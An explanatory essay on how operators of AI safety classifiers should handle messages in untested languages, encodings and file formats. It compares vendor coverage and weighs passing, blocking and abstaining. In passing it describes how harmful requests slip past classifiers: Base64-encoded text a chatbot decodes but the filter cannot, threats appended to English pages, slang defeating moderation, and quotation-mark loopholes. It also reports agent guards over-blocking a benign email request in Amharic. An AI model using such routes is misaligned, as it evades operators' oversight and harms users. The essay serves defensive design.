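# How safety classifiers should handle inputs outside their validated coverage

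## What it means for an input to be outside a classifier's validated coverage

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, guardrail or monitor, is an automated system that scores an AI model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. A company that runs a chatbot may use one classifier to stop requests for help with fraud before they reach the chatbot, and another to stop abusive replies before they reach the user. Developers estimate how often a classifier errs by testing it on examples whose correct answers they already know, but these tests cover only some languages and formats. Eventually a user will write in a language the developers never tested, or paste in code written in a rarely used programming language. Such inputs are outside the classifier's validated coverage, but it still scores them. The operator then has to decide how far to trust the score and what to do with the message.

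### From a message to an action

A safety classifier takes in the text of a message and computes a score. A threshold turns the score into a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the surrounding system acts on the verdict.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails rates a message and decides whether to block it in separate steps. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use it with their AI models. Its content filters cover six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, each message gets a confidence rating of none, low, medium or high in each category, and the customer chooses a filter strength. At low strength, the filter blocks only messages rated high. At medium strength, it blocks those rated medium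 or high, and at high strength, it blocks anything rated above none. A message rated medium for violence can therefore be blocked for one customer and allowed for another, because they have set different thresholds for the same rating.

The action is also a separate choice. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the ordinary set-up, in which a flagged input returns a message the customer wrote in advance instead of the chatbot's answer. If the input passes, the filters check the answer. Customers can also switch the action off. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes a sample record in which a filter set to high strength detected violence with low confidence, but the action is "NONE" because the customer only wanted to see what the filter would catch. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI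 workflows* (2026) introduces an interface that takes no action itself and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each check. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the developer sets the threshold and decides whether to block, bypass, retry or send the message to a human reviewer.

The operator decides what to do after the classifier produces a score, and can consider things the score leaves out, such as whether anyone ever tested the classifier on that kind of input.

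### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 messages in English, 20 of which are harmful. The harm rate, the share of a given group of inputs that is harmful, is 2 per cent. The classifier flags 18 of the 20 harmful messages, so its recall, the share of harmful inputs that it flags, is 90 per cent. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless messages, so its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 5 per cent. About a quarter of the 67 messages it flagged were harmful.

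The harm rate can change with the people writing in even if the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the same classifier received 1,000 messages from a group with a harm rate of 20 per cent, it would catch 180 harmful messages, miss 20 and raise 40 false alarms. Most of its flags would now be right, but it would miss ten times as many harmful messages as before.

If the next 1,000 messages are in Zulu, a language in which nobody has tested the classifier, and it again flags 67, the operator doesn't know how many of those 67 are harmful. It might be 18 or 2. The operator also doesn't know how many of the 933 unflagged messages are harmful. To find out, someone who reads Zulu would have to label a sample.

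A classifier's validated coverage is the set of kinds of input on which somebody has done that work and measured its error rates. A "kind" here can be a language, a script, an encoding, a programming language or a file format. An out-of-coverage input is one of a kind on which nobody has measured them. It need not be suspicious or even odd. For a classifier that its developers tested on English prose, Python code and JPEG images, all of these are out of coverage:

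- a question in Zulu about how to cook pumpkin
- the string "SGFwcHkgYmlydGhkYXk=", which is "Happy birthday" in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits
- a payroll routine in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960
- a holiday photograph in the TIFF format

Validated coverage is a matter of degree, because a small test set gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a classifier catches 18 of 20 harmful test messages in a language, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recall is about 68 to 99 per cent. A language with only 20 harmful test examples is therefore barely inside coverage.

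### Pretraining, training and testing

A modern safety classifier usually starts as a general language model, pretrained on a very large amount of text with no labels for harm. The developers then train it as a classifier on examples they have labelled safe or unsafe. Finally, they test it on other labelled examples that they kept out of the training, and only these test examples determine its validated coverage.

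People easily confuse a classifier's pretraining data, labelled training data and test data. An imaginary classifier might be pretrained on much of the web, trained on labelled examples in English and French, and tested on examples in English and Welsh. English is in all three sets. French is out of coverage because it isn't in the tests, however well the classifier may do on it. Welsh is in coverage because it is in the tests, even though the classifier never trained on a labelled Welsh example. Zulu appears only in the pretraining data. A chatbot built on the same model answers in fluent Zulu, which is some reason to hope that the classifier can handle Zulu too, but nobody has measured whether it does.

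For the same reason, "unvalidated" and "out of distribution" are different properties. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike its reference data an input is, whether or not the input is harmful. If its reference data are the imaginary classifier's training examples, it should accept French inputs and flag Welsh ones. An operator who wants to flag inputs for which the classifier's error rates are unknown needs the opposite result, because those rates are known for Welsh but not for French.

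### The coverage of a real product

AWS's language labels come close to separating two of the three sets. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "Optimized and supported" means AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for a language, and "Supported" means it has tested them without tuning. French has the first label and Welsh the second. The labels don't cover pretraining.

They also vary between filters within the same product. Where a filter comes in tiers, the counts below are for the Standard tier, which supports more languages. Each script is counted as a separate entry, as AWS does.

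| Filter | What it looks for | Languages and scripts listed | Zulu, Hausa and Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied topics | Subjects that the customer has ruled out | 100, of which 17 tuned | Listed |
| Content filters | The six headings of harm, including prompt attacks | 84, of which 17 tuned | Not listed |
| Sensitive information | Personal data such as names and account numbers | 17, all tuned | Not listed |
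| Contextual grounding | Answers that stray from a source document or from the question | 3, all tuned | Not listed |
| Word filters | Exact words and phrases | 3, none tuned | Not listed |

Because the first two rows differ, the same message can be inside one filter's coverage and outside another's. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank that keeps its assistant away from illegal investment advice. Suppose a customer of that bank asks, in Zulu, for a tip on inside information and adds a threat. The denied-topics filter, which AWS has tested on Zulu, handles the request for the tip, while the content filters, whose language list does not include Zulu, handle the threat. Both process the same message in parallel, so Zulu coverage can only be determined for each filter, not for the product as a whole.

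Validated coverage depends on script as well as language, so a user can leave it by typing the same language in another script. AWS's content-filter list includes Hindi in its own script as one of 17 tuned entries. The list omits Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it on a phone, although that version appears under denied topics. Russian is on the content-filter list in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but AWS has tuned neither version.

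AWS says that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." Taken literally, this is a claim about accuracy, which nobody can know for a language that nobody has tested, and AWS gives no measurements to support it. The claim also doesn't fit some filters well. A word filter that looks for an exact Zulu phrase will presumably find it, even if it misses the inflected forms. The sentence is best read as a warning not to rely on Guardrails in unsupported languages. The actual loss of accuracy would have to be measured, and it may well differ between Hausa and Latin-script Hindi.

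On AWS's language list, "Supported" means that AWS ran tests, but the list doesn't include recall or false-alarm rates for any language. AWS "strongly" recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use. A customer who tests Zulu with enough labelled examples brings it inside coverage for that one application.

Such a result can go out of date, however. AWS added Spanish and French in December 2024, as announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024). Six months later, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced the Standard tier, which supports up to 60 languages. The older Classic tier still supports three, so two customers of the same product can have very different coverage. AWS also updates the underlying models from time to time without any action by the customer, so error rates measured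 before an update may not hold after it. For this reason, AWS advises customers to keep testing.

#### Code and images

Support for program code is newer, and its extent is harder to determine. AWS extended its filters to harmful content in comments, variable and function names, and string literals (quoted text within a program), according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025). Customers on the Classic tier do not get this support, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Htut's AWS blog post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails expands support for code domain*, put the number of programming languages at twelve. The aggregator AWS News Feed, in its summary of the post under the same title, lists Python, JavaScript, Java and C++ among them.

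AWS's current documentation does not list the programming languages that are covered. *Code domain support* sorts inputs into descriptions of code in ordinary language, code alone, and mixtures of the two, with examples in Python, Java and something like JavaScript. A developer who maintains COBOL cannot tell from it whether COBOL is covered. Mixtures make coverage even less clear, because a COBOL program with English comments is partly in a language that AWS has tuned for and partly in one that it may never have tried.

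The limits for images are explicit. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* restricts the filter to PNG and JPEG files and says that it evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image. The interface has the same format limit, since AWS's *GuardrailImageBlock* requires a format field whose only valid values are "png" and "jpeg". A TIFF photograph therefore cannot be submitted as it is, and the developer has to notice the problem and either convert the file or reject it.

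There is no such check for text. AWS's *Concepts* describes a message to the new scoring interface as a role (whether the text comes from the user, the model or the system's instructions) and up to ten blocks of content. So far the interface accepts only text blocks, each holding a bare string, and there is no field for the language or the encoding. The pumpkin question and the Base64 greeting are submitted exactly as English is, and nothing in the format of the result marks them as untested. One field in the older interface is also easy to misread. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* defines coverage as a count of the characters and images that the guardrail checked, so a Zulu message could come back with every character "guarded" by a filter that AWS itself calls ineffective in Zulu.

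### Four responses

An operator who knows, or suspects, that an input is out of coverage can respond in four ways:

- pass through: let the classifier's ordinary verdict stand, with no special treatment
- block: refuse the input because it is out of coverage
- abstain: have the classifier return "no verdict" instead of safe or unsafe
- escalate: send the input on to a translator or decoder, a stronger checker, a less capable answering model or a person

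Evaluating a classifier that can abstain requires two more measures. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which the classifier gives a verdict. Technical papers call this "coverage", which is easy to confuse with validated coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. If the classifier in the earlier count answers on the 1,000 English messages and abstains on the 1,000 Zulu ones, its answer rate is 50 per cent. It makes 51 errors on the English messages (2 misses and 49 false alarms), so its selective risk is 5.1 per cent.

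Those figures do not determine what happens to the Zulu messages. A system can block or escalate a message, but "no verdict" is only a classifier output, which another part of the system must turn into an action. Not all existing interfaces can represent it. In AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the field that reports the guardrail's action has two valid values, one for an intervention and one for none, so a developer who wanted a third would have to build it separately.

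That developer would then have to write a rule for handling abstentions. If the code lets through every message that isn't flagged, then any message the classifier abstains on goes through unchecked. This is laxer than using the classifier's ordinary verdict, which might have flagged the message. If the code admits only messages judged safe, it blocks every message the classifier abstains on.

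## The case for letting the ordinary verdict stand

Letting the ordinary verdict stand takes no extra work. The system scores the Zulu question about pumpkin, applies the same threshold it uses for English, and passes or blocks the message. Sometimes this is negligence, but an operator who has thought about it can have good reasons to treat Zulu like everything else.

### Most unusual messages are harmless

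People mostly write in Zulu because they speak Zulu. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 Zulu messages are harmful, the same 2 per cent as in the English example, and that the classifier is much worse in Zulu, catching only 10 of them. If its false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, it also stops 49 of the 980 harmless messages. An operator who blocks all Zulu messages instead will stop the other 10 harmful ones but also another 931 harmless ones, about 93 for each extra harmful message stopped.

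This is plainly a bad trade for a recipe site, but it might be a good one for a chatbot that could give real help with a biological weapon.

The ratio also depends on the harm rate. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were harmful and the classifier caught half of them, blocking all 1,000 would stop fewer than eight harmless messages for each extra harmful one. Operators can't take the harm rate from published test sets, because the people who build them collect harmful examples on purpose. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a test set for the languages of Singapore in which 76.6 per cent of the items are unsafe. Operators have to measure the harm rate in their own traffic, and it can rise if people start choosing Zulu because the filter is weak in that language.

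Even measures milder than blocking fall mostly on honest users. If the operator sends every Zulu message to a translator first, Zulu speakers face a delay that English speakers don't. But letting the ordinary verdict stand can also be unfair to honest users, because it leaves the classifier's false alarms in place. In Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the metro) is a common way of expressing frustration, but Chua and colleagues found that most classifiers flagged it as serious self-harm.

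### Some skill carries over between languages

A classifier trained to recognise harm in one language can recognise some of it in another. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier, which the Singapore government uses. The researchers trained a small network to judge harm from the output of an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text in many languages into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning. Their training data contained little or no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Words from those languages appeared only where Singlish speakers had mixed them in.

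On RabakBench, the classifier's F1 score was 88 in Singlish, at least 78 in both Chinese and Malay, and 67 in Tamil. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because most RabakBench examples are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would score about 87, so the scores are more useful for comparing languages than for judging the classifier's quality. Much of the classifier's skill seems to have carried over to Chinese and Malay, and less to Tamil.

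### Other safeguards may catch what the classifier misses

A chatbot can usually refuse a harmful message that the classifier misses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of the harmful requests in one set of tests. If a chatbot did as well in Zulu, and its failures were independent of the classifier's, only about one of the 10 harmful Zulu messages that the classifier missed would get a harmful answer.

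Some evidence suggests that refusals hold up across languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84 per cent of responses to requests that broke the rules were harmless, with minimal differences between seven languages. But all seven (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian) have many speakers and a lot of text online. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that both models and classifiers did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English.

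That result also makes it unlikely that the two layers fail independently. If the classifier and the chatbot both handle Zulu poorly, they will often miss the same messages. Tan and colleagues show a case in which Singaporean acronyms and slang bypassed both a chatbot's safety training and OpenAI's moderation classifier, and the chatbot produced unsafe content. A filter on the chatbot's answers has the same problem. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that the Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the answer through its classifiers. But if the chatbot answers in Zulu, the second check is out of coverage too.

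An operator who relies on other layers therefore has to know which ones it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, and that the general-use form, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Companies also use classifiers where no model is answering, to screen game chat, product listings and comments on news sites. If someone posts a threat in Zulu in a game and the classifier misses it, there is no chatbot to refuse, and the threat may go unchecked until a player reads it.

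### Azure's language policy

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, lets the ordinary verdict stand for languages outside its validated coverage. Microsoft says it has trained and tested the models in Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Customers can use the service in other languages, "but the quality might vary", and Microsoft tells them to run their own tests in every case.

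A separate Microsoft list has more than 100 entries, including Zulu, Hausa, Amharic and one called "Unknown language". Microsoft labels all of them "Supported" but only the eight "Specially trained". This is confusing for anyone who also uses AWS, because both companies list Welsh as "Supported" but only AWS says it has tested it.

The distinction goes back to the product's launch, when Zarfati (2023) wrote in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* that Microsoft had trained the model on more than 100 languages and officially supported eight. The larger number may refer to pretraining and the smaller one to labelled examples and tests. If so, pretraining would have included Zulu, but nobody would have tested the model on it.

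Microsoft's "might vary" is a weaker warning than AWS's "ineffective", and it fits the available results better. When Tan and colleagues ran Azure on RabakBench, its F1 scores were 66 to 67 in both Chinese, one of the eight languages Microsoft tested, and Malay, which Microsoft didn't test. (Chua and colleagues measured a higher score in Chinese, 74.) Azure scored only 49 in Tamil, although Microsoft's list gives Tamil the same label as Malay.

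However, Microsoft warns in its *Transparency Note* that the service "might not be able to detect inappropriate content" in languages outside its training and testing. It adds in its documentation on severity levels that false-alarm rates may also vary, so a Singlish speaker complaining about a bad day could be wrongly flagged.

### What the developer receives

These warnings are all in the documentation. None of them comes with the score.

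Microsoft's *Text Operations* describes what a developer sends and receives. The request contains the text and optional settings, such as which categories to check. It has no field for the language, because the service detects that itself. The response gives a severity for each category, normally 0, 2, 4 or 6, and any matches to the customer's own list of banned terms. It doesn't give the detected language, a confidence score or any sign of whether Microsoft has tested the service in that language. A developer who submits the pumpkin question will probably get four zeros, as they would for the same question in English.

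Microsoft's *QuickStart*, a guide for new users, labels a severity of 0 "Safe". Microsoft's guardrails for AI applications use the same four levels and let content rated safe through, whatever threshold the customer has set.

The documented response from Content Safety doesn't indicate when a message is in an untested language, although Microsoft does tell developers about similar gaps elsewhere. If the content filter in Azure OpenAI is down, the request still goes through, but the response includes the error message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft also sells a language-detection service that returns "unknown" when it can't identify a language, according to Microsoft's *How to use language detection*.

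Microsoft's *Content Moderator Client* describes a 2022 preview interface that had a language setting and a confidence score. The current interface has neither. The confidence score might not have helped much, since a classifier can be confident and wrong, but a language field in the response would let customers find their Zulu messages.

### A low score has two meanings

The main objection to letting the ordinary verdict stand is that the caller can't tell whether a low score means the classifier could interpret the message and detected nothing wrong, or couldn't interpret it.

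The *Transparency Note* illustrates this with two English sentences. "You are a good person" correctly gets a 0, and "You are an idiot" also gets a 0 when the system misses it. In English, the customer can at least estimate how often such misses happen. A sample program in the *QuickStart* gives 0 a third meaning by printing it when the result for a category is missing.

The earlier numbers show how much information is lost. In English, the classifier left 933 messages unflagged and 2 of them were harmful, so an unflagged message had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful, down from 2 per cent before the check. If the classifier understands no Zulu and flags nothing, all 1,000 messages come back with a clean result, including the 20 harmful ones, and the chance is still 2 per cent, the same as before the check.

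Someone who favours passing messages through can accept all of this and still argue for letting them in because 98 per cent are harmless. That may be a good enough reason, but it rests entirely on the low harm rate, so the operator shouldn't count the classifier as a layer of defence in Zulu.

### Testing and sampling

The best reply to the objection is that customers can find out what a low score means in the languages they care about by testing the classifier before launch, then regularly having people check its verdicts on a sample of live messages. Microsoft recommends both. This is sensible, but it is a lot of work for the customer.

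Someone has to label test messages in each language. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category, or 200 for its four categories. Even if all 50 in a category were harmful and the classifier caught 45, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall would run from about 78 to 97 per cent. The customer would also need harmless examples to measure false alarms.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, made a more serious effort. To build RabakBench, Chua and colleagues had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 examples, used those labels to choose three language models as labellers, and had the models label 1,341 examples. Language professionals then attended workshops for Chinese, Malay and Tamil and agreed on 20 reference translations for each language over three rounds. For LionGuard 2, native speakers also helped produce a separate set of 391 test cases.

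Machine-translating an English test set would be much cheaper, but Tasawong and colleagues argue that translated tests miss nuances in languages with little online text. They call for tests that people write in the language itself.

Sampling live traffic is hard because the customer has to check messages that the classifier didn't flag to find the harmful ones it missed. If 2 per cent of messages are harmful, a Zulu reader would have to go through about 2,500 randomly chosen messages to find 50 harmful ones. A company that receives 40 Zulu messages a month would need more than five years to collect 2,500.

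The customer also has to find the Zulu messages. Content Safety doesn't identify a message's language, so this requires a separate language detector. Microsoft warns that its own detector is less reliable on short fragments, may miss some dialects, and doesn't support Chinese written in Latin letters. The customer has to store messages itself too, and meet any privacy duties that follow, because Microsoft doesn't keep prompts for content filtering.

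A large company with many Zulu-speaking users can do all this, and probably should, but a small developer mostly can't and has to rely on the low harm rate and the other layers. Sampling also finds a missed threat only after somebody has received it.

### Passing through by default

So far the operator has known about the problem and decided to accept it. Many probably never make that decision.

A developer might find the service in Microsoft's catalogue, where the entry for *Azure AI Content Safety* advertises support for "more than 100 languages" and doesn't mention the eight tested languages. The product's FAQ gives multilingual moderation as a reason to switch from an older Microsoft service and links to the language list, but includes no warning. The developer might then send some text, get a 0, see that 0 means safe, and launch the product. Nothing in the request or the response indicates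 that some languages are untested, so the product would pass Zulu text through without anyone having chosen that.

Another company could run the same code on purpose. Its staff would know that Zulu is outside the eight languages, have an estimate of how many Zulu messages are harmful, and have checked whether their chatbot refuses harmful requests in Zulu. They would also have a Zulu speaker read a sample each month, and would have decided in advance how many misses would make them stop passing Zulu messages through. If the classifier catches only 3 of 20 threats, this company will find out from its own sample, while the first developer will probably find out from a complaint.

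## The case for blocking what the classifier was not tested on

An operator who blocks out-of-coverage inputs lists the languages and formats the classifier has been tested on and refuses everything else. The operator refuses the harmless Zulu question about pumpkin until someone tests the classifier in Zulu. This is a heavy burden on honest users, so blocking needs a good argument, and the best-known one is much older than safety classifiers.

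### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information stored in computers. One of them, which they credited to E. Glaser, is called fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." If nobody has decided whether a user may open a file, the user can't open it. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that the designers of a large system will always think too little about some cases, and that refusing access in those cases is safer.

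By default, a system normally lets through any input its safety classifier doesn't flag. Blocking out-of-coverage inputs keeps this default for English but adds an earlier check, so the system relies on the classifier's verdict only if the input's language has been approved.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that mistakes are easier to notice under this rule. Suppose an operator has tested Welsh but forgotten to add it to the list of allowed languages. Welsh speakers get refusals, one of them complains, and the operator fixes the list. Now suppose the operator instead keeps a list of languages to refuse, and forgets Zulu. Harmful Zulu messages go through, and the people who sent them have no reason to report it.

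Users are less likely to report a wrongful refusal by a public chatbot than one by an office computer in 1975. A Zulu speaker who gets a refusal may close the page, and a complaint written in Zulu might be blocked by the same filter. Still, the operator can count refusals automatically, while someone has to read messages to find the harmful ones the classifier missed.

### Full recognition before processing

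Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, applies a similar rule to the data a program receives. Programmers should define the acceptable inputs with exact rules, called a grammar, and write a recogniser that checks each input against them before the rest of the program processes it. Its slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", and LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* calls the approach "the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted inputs".

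*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a 2011 paper by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, illustrates the case for rejecting unrecognized input with SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. Attackers type SQL into web forms, hoping the database will run it. Developers often respond by banning suspicious patterns, which fails because SQL is too complicated for simple pattern matching. The paper recommends defining the small part of SQL that the application needs and rejecting everything else. Many mail scanners can apply the same rule by rejecting password-protected ZIP files, which they can't open to check for viruses.

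Another of their examples, the network intrusion detection system, is closer to a safety classifier. It watches the traffic going to another computer and looks for attacks. Work published in 1998 showed that an attacker could craft traffic that the detector would piece together into one message and the target into another. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a detector that interprets traffic differently from its target can even do harm, by creating a false expectation of security. A classifier in front of a chatbot has the same problem. If the chatbot can decode Base64 and the classifier can't, the classifier scores the encoded text while the chatbot answers the question inside it.

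Early Internet programmers followed different advice from Jon Postel, who wrote the specification for one of the network's basic protocols: "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues grant that this helped different systems work together, but they think it made them less secure. An operator who lets through inputs in every language, including those the classifier was not tested on, makes much the same trade-off.

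### Formats have grammars, languages don't

The analogy with LangSec works well for file formats and programming languages, because a program can check that a file is a complete PNG or that code is valid COBOL. Passing the check shows only that the input is of a kind someone has tested, since a valid PNG can show anything.

Encodings are harder to recognise. Base64 has exact rules, but ordinary words can satisfy them by accident. "Pumpkins" is a valid Base64 string because it has eight letters, all in the Base64 alphabet. A recogniser can check whether a string could be Base64, but not whether the writer intended it as Base64.

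Human languages have no complete specification. No grammar determines whether a sentence is Singlish, English with some Malay in it, or badly typed. Sassaman and colleagues claim that a system whose inputs "cannot be simply parsed cannot in practice be made secure". Taken literally, that rules out English as much as Zulu, so LangSec gives an operator no reason to accept one and refuse the other. The reason has to be that the operator knows the classifier's error rates in English but not in Zulu, which means that for languages the case for blocking rests on fail-safe defaults.

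### Building the block

The list of accepted inputs has to be specific. "Hindi" is too broad an entry if the tests covered only Hindi in its own script. AWS's language lists show that one product can need a separate list for each filter. Each entry should record the classifier version tested, the test date, the number of examples and the error rates. When the vendor updates the model, the operator should rerun the tests or remove the entry.

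A recogniser then compares each input with the list before it reaches the chatbot. It has to decode files in full, since anyone can rename a TIFF to end in ".png". For text, the recogniser is usually a language detector, and under a strict rule the system refuses text whose language comes back as "unknown". The recogniser also has to cover every route into the system. At least one commercial gateway runs its guardrails on chat messages but not on uploaded files, and its usage records don't show that the files go unchecked.

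The refusal message should give the real reason. Someone who asks about pumpkin in Zulu and reads that the message "violates our safety policy" will be confused or insulted. A better message, translated into Zulu in advance, would say that the service can't yet check messages in Zulu and list the languages it accepts. The operator should also record these refusals separately from messages flagged as harmful, to avoid mistaking a rise in Zulu messages for a rise in abuse.

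Users may get unexplained refusals even where nobody has decided to block their language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email, before the agent carries them out. They translated the user's instruction and left everything else unchanged. A guard built on the model Nemotron 3.5 blocked 36 per cent of the agent's steps when the instruction "Please show me my unread emails" was in English, and 93 per cent when it was in Amharic. This was one of the worst cases in the study and covers only 14 steps, but a user who met it would be better off being told that the service doesn't support Amharic.

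Finally, the operator needs a way to add languages to the list after launch. Refusal counts show which languages are in demand, but the operator also needs a test set for each one. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a cheap way to make one. It reports machine-translating English tests into eight widely used languages or varieties, including Japanese, Dutch and Canadian French, and then checking that the translations had kept their format and safety-relevant features. The translation model's training data covered more than 450 languages, so an operator could try the same method in many others.

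The translations may be worse in languages with less text online. Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who read neither Swahili nor Amharic, checked theirs with two AI judges and by translating the text back into English. They repaired four of the 58 Amharic instructions, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner", and none of the 58 Swahili ones. Translated tests can also miss what people actually write, as Tasawong and colleagues argued. A translated set is a reasonable first screen, but a fluent reader should check it before the language goes on the list.

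### Unreadable verdicts and wrong ones

Some software already blocks when a classifier gives no usable answer. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a library that gives many guard models the same interface. According to its documentation page *Types*, every result has a field called "valid" that is true or false, with no value for "no verdict".

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, writes its verdicts as text that the library then has to read. According to Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard*, if the library can't find a verdict on the user's request, it sets "valid" to false, as it would for a harmful request, and adds a note that it couldn't read the output. It does the same if it is checking a chatbot's response and can't find the verdict on that. Engineers call this failing closed. The page *gpt oss safeguard* describes the same rule for another guard model.

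If a check fails to run, for example because the developer gave an invalid model name, OpenAI's Guardrails library by default reports that the check wasn't triggered and carries on instead of blocking. Confusingly, OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" to mean refusing by default, which is closer to what OpenAI calls "fail-secure".

Failing closed is sensible, but it does little for out-of-coverage inputs, because a classifier that cannot process Zulu can still return a correctly formatted "not harmful". *SingGuard* (2026) reports WildGuard's results on two multilingual sets of user prompts. In both sets, more than 96 per cent of the prompts WildGuard flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 64 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one set and 39 per cent in the other. Some of the misses may have been unreadable outputs, which the evaluation counted as errors,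 but the paper describes the general pattern as models failing to flag unsafe prompts in languages other than English.

The agent study separates the two problems more cleanly because the researchers forced most of the open models to answer in a fixed format. One of these models, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 54 per cent of unsafe steps when the user's instruction was in English and about 47 per cent when it was in Amharic. A rule about unreadable verdicts wouldn't have detected this drop. To block inputs outside its coverage, the system has to examine the inputs themselves, because the verdicts may look normal.

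### Objections

Blocking shuts out people who have done nothing wrong, and it shuts them out by language, so the burden falls on some groups far more than others. It also treats every untested language as if the classifier were bad at it, which may be false. In the agent study, a guard built on Gemini 3.8 Flash made no more errors with instructions in Swahili or Amharic than in English. An operator who had refused Swahili until that result came in would have turned people away for nothing. (The guard did equally well with the instruction removed altogether, so its success may not carry over to a classifier that has to judge the user's own words.)

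Mixed-language text is a practical problem for any list. If one Zulu word is enough for a refusal, the filter will block English messages that mention a Zulu song title. If the filter goes by the main language, someone can get a Zulu threat through by putting it at the end of a page of English. The operator can split the message and check each part, but short fragments are hard to identify, and a classifier tested on French and English separately may behave differently when they appear together. The agent study provides some evidence of this. Translation changed 4.1 per cent of one guard's verdicts where the agent's English notes repeated the request, and 2.4 per cent where they didn't, after subtracting the changes caused by a trivial spacing edit. Several other guards showed the reverse pattern, so an operator can't assume that either situation is easier.

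A strict rule also causes trouble when users quote untested text. It would refuse a student who pastes in a Zulu sentence and asks in English what it means, or a programmer who pastes in an error log containing a long Base64 string, even though the untested part is what they need help with. Exempting quoted text would fix this, but then anyone could get past the rule by adding quotation marks.

The objection I would expect to matter most inside a company is about incentives.

 

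Refused users complain, and sales staff pass the complaints on, while nobody complains about a language that was added to the list without proper tests. The visibility of refusals, which Saltzer and Schroeder valued, therefore creates pressure to widen the list. The easiest way to relieve that pressure is to run a few translated examples and declare the language supported. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles also include making a protection easy enough that people use it correctly, and preferring a lock that needs two keys to a lock that needs one. For the list, this could mean a quick, well-funded testing process, with final approval from someone who doesn't answer for sales.

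### Blocking only the most dangerous capabilities

Defenders of blocking can answer many of these objections by using it in fewer places. The arithmetic from the recipe site shows why. If *h* is the harm rate, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the number of extra harmless messages that a full block refuses for each extra harmful one it stops is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) / (*h*(1 − *r*)).

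With a harm rate of 2 per cent, recall of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, we get the earlier figure of 93 additional harmless messages blocked for each additional harmful one. If the classifier catches no harmful messages in Zulu, the figure falls only to 47, because most messages are harmless.

Suppose a science chatbot receives 10,000 Zulu messages, one of which seeks help with a dangerous pathogen. If the classifier has the same recall and false-alarm rate, blocking all Zulu messages refuses about 19,000 more harmless messages for each extra harmful one stopped. If the dangerous help is available only through a specialised biology tool, and 100 of the messages would use that tool, including the harmful one, then blocking Zulu only for the tool reduces the ratio to about 190 to one. Many people would accept that many refusals to prevent a serious chance of mass deaths,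 and Zulu speakers could still use the rest of the chatbot.

Operators can limit a block to the dangerous capability only if they can detect its use without understanding the message. A bank can easily let its assistant answer questions in any language but make transfers only in tested ones, because the software can detect when the assistant is about to call the transfer function. A rule that blocks "Zulu messages about pathogens" is much weaker, because the classifier must first recognise the topic in Zulu, and nobody has tested whether it can.

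## The case for abstaining

Supporters of abstaining argue that a classifier's vendor should report measurements and leave the action to the customer, who knows more about the harm a missed message could do. A bank that lets its assistant make transfers only in tested languages knows roughly what a fraudulent transfer would cost, but the company that sold it the classifier doesn't. The same classifier may also screen comments on a recipe site, where a missed message does much less harm, or questions to a science chatbot, where it does much more. If nobody has tested the classifier in Zulu, supporters say it should return "no verdict" for a Zulu message.

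Abstaining removes the ambiguity of a low score and gives the operator a rule to check. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on models that can decline to answer, argues that abstention turns raw uncertainty into "concrete, auditable decision rules". For example, an auditor can check the rule "hold every message without a verdict for a moderator" against the system's logs.

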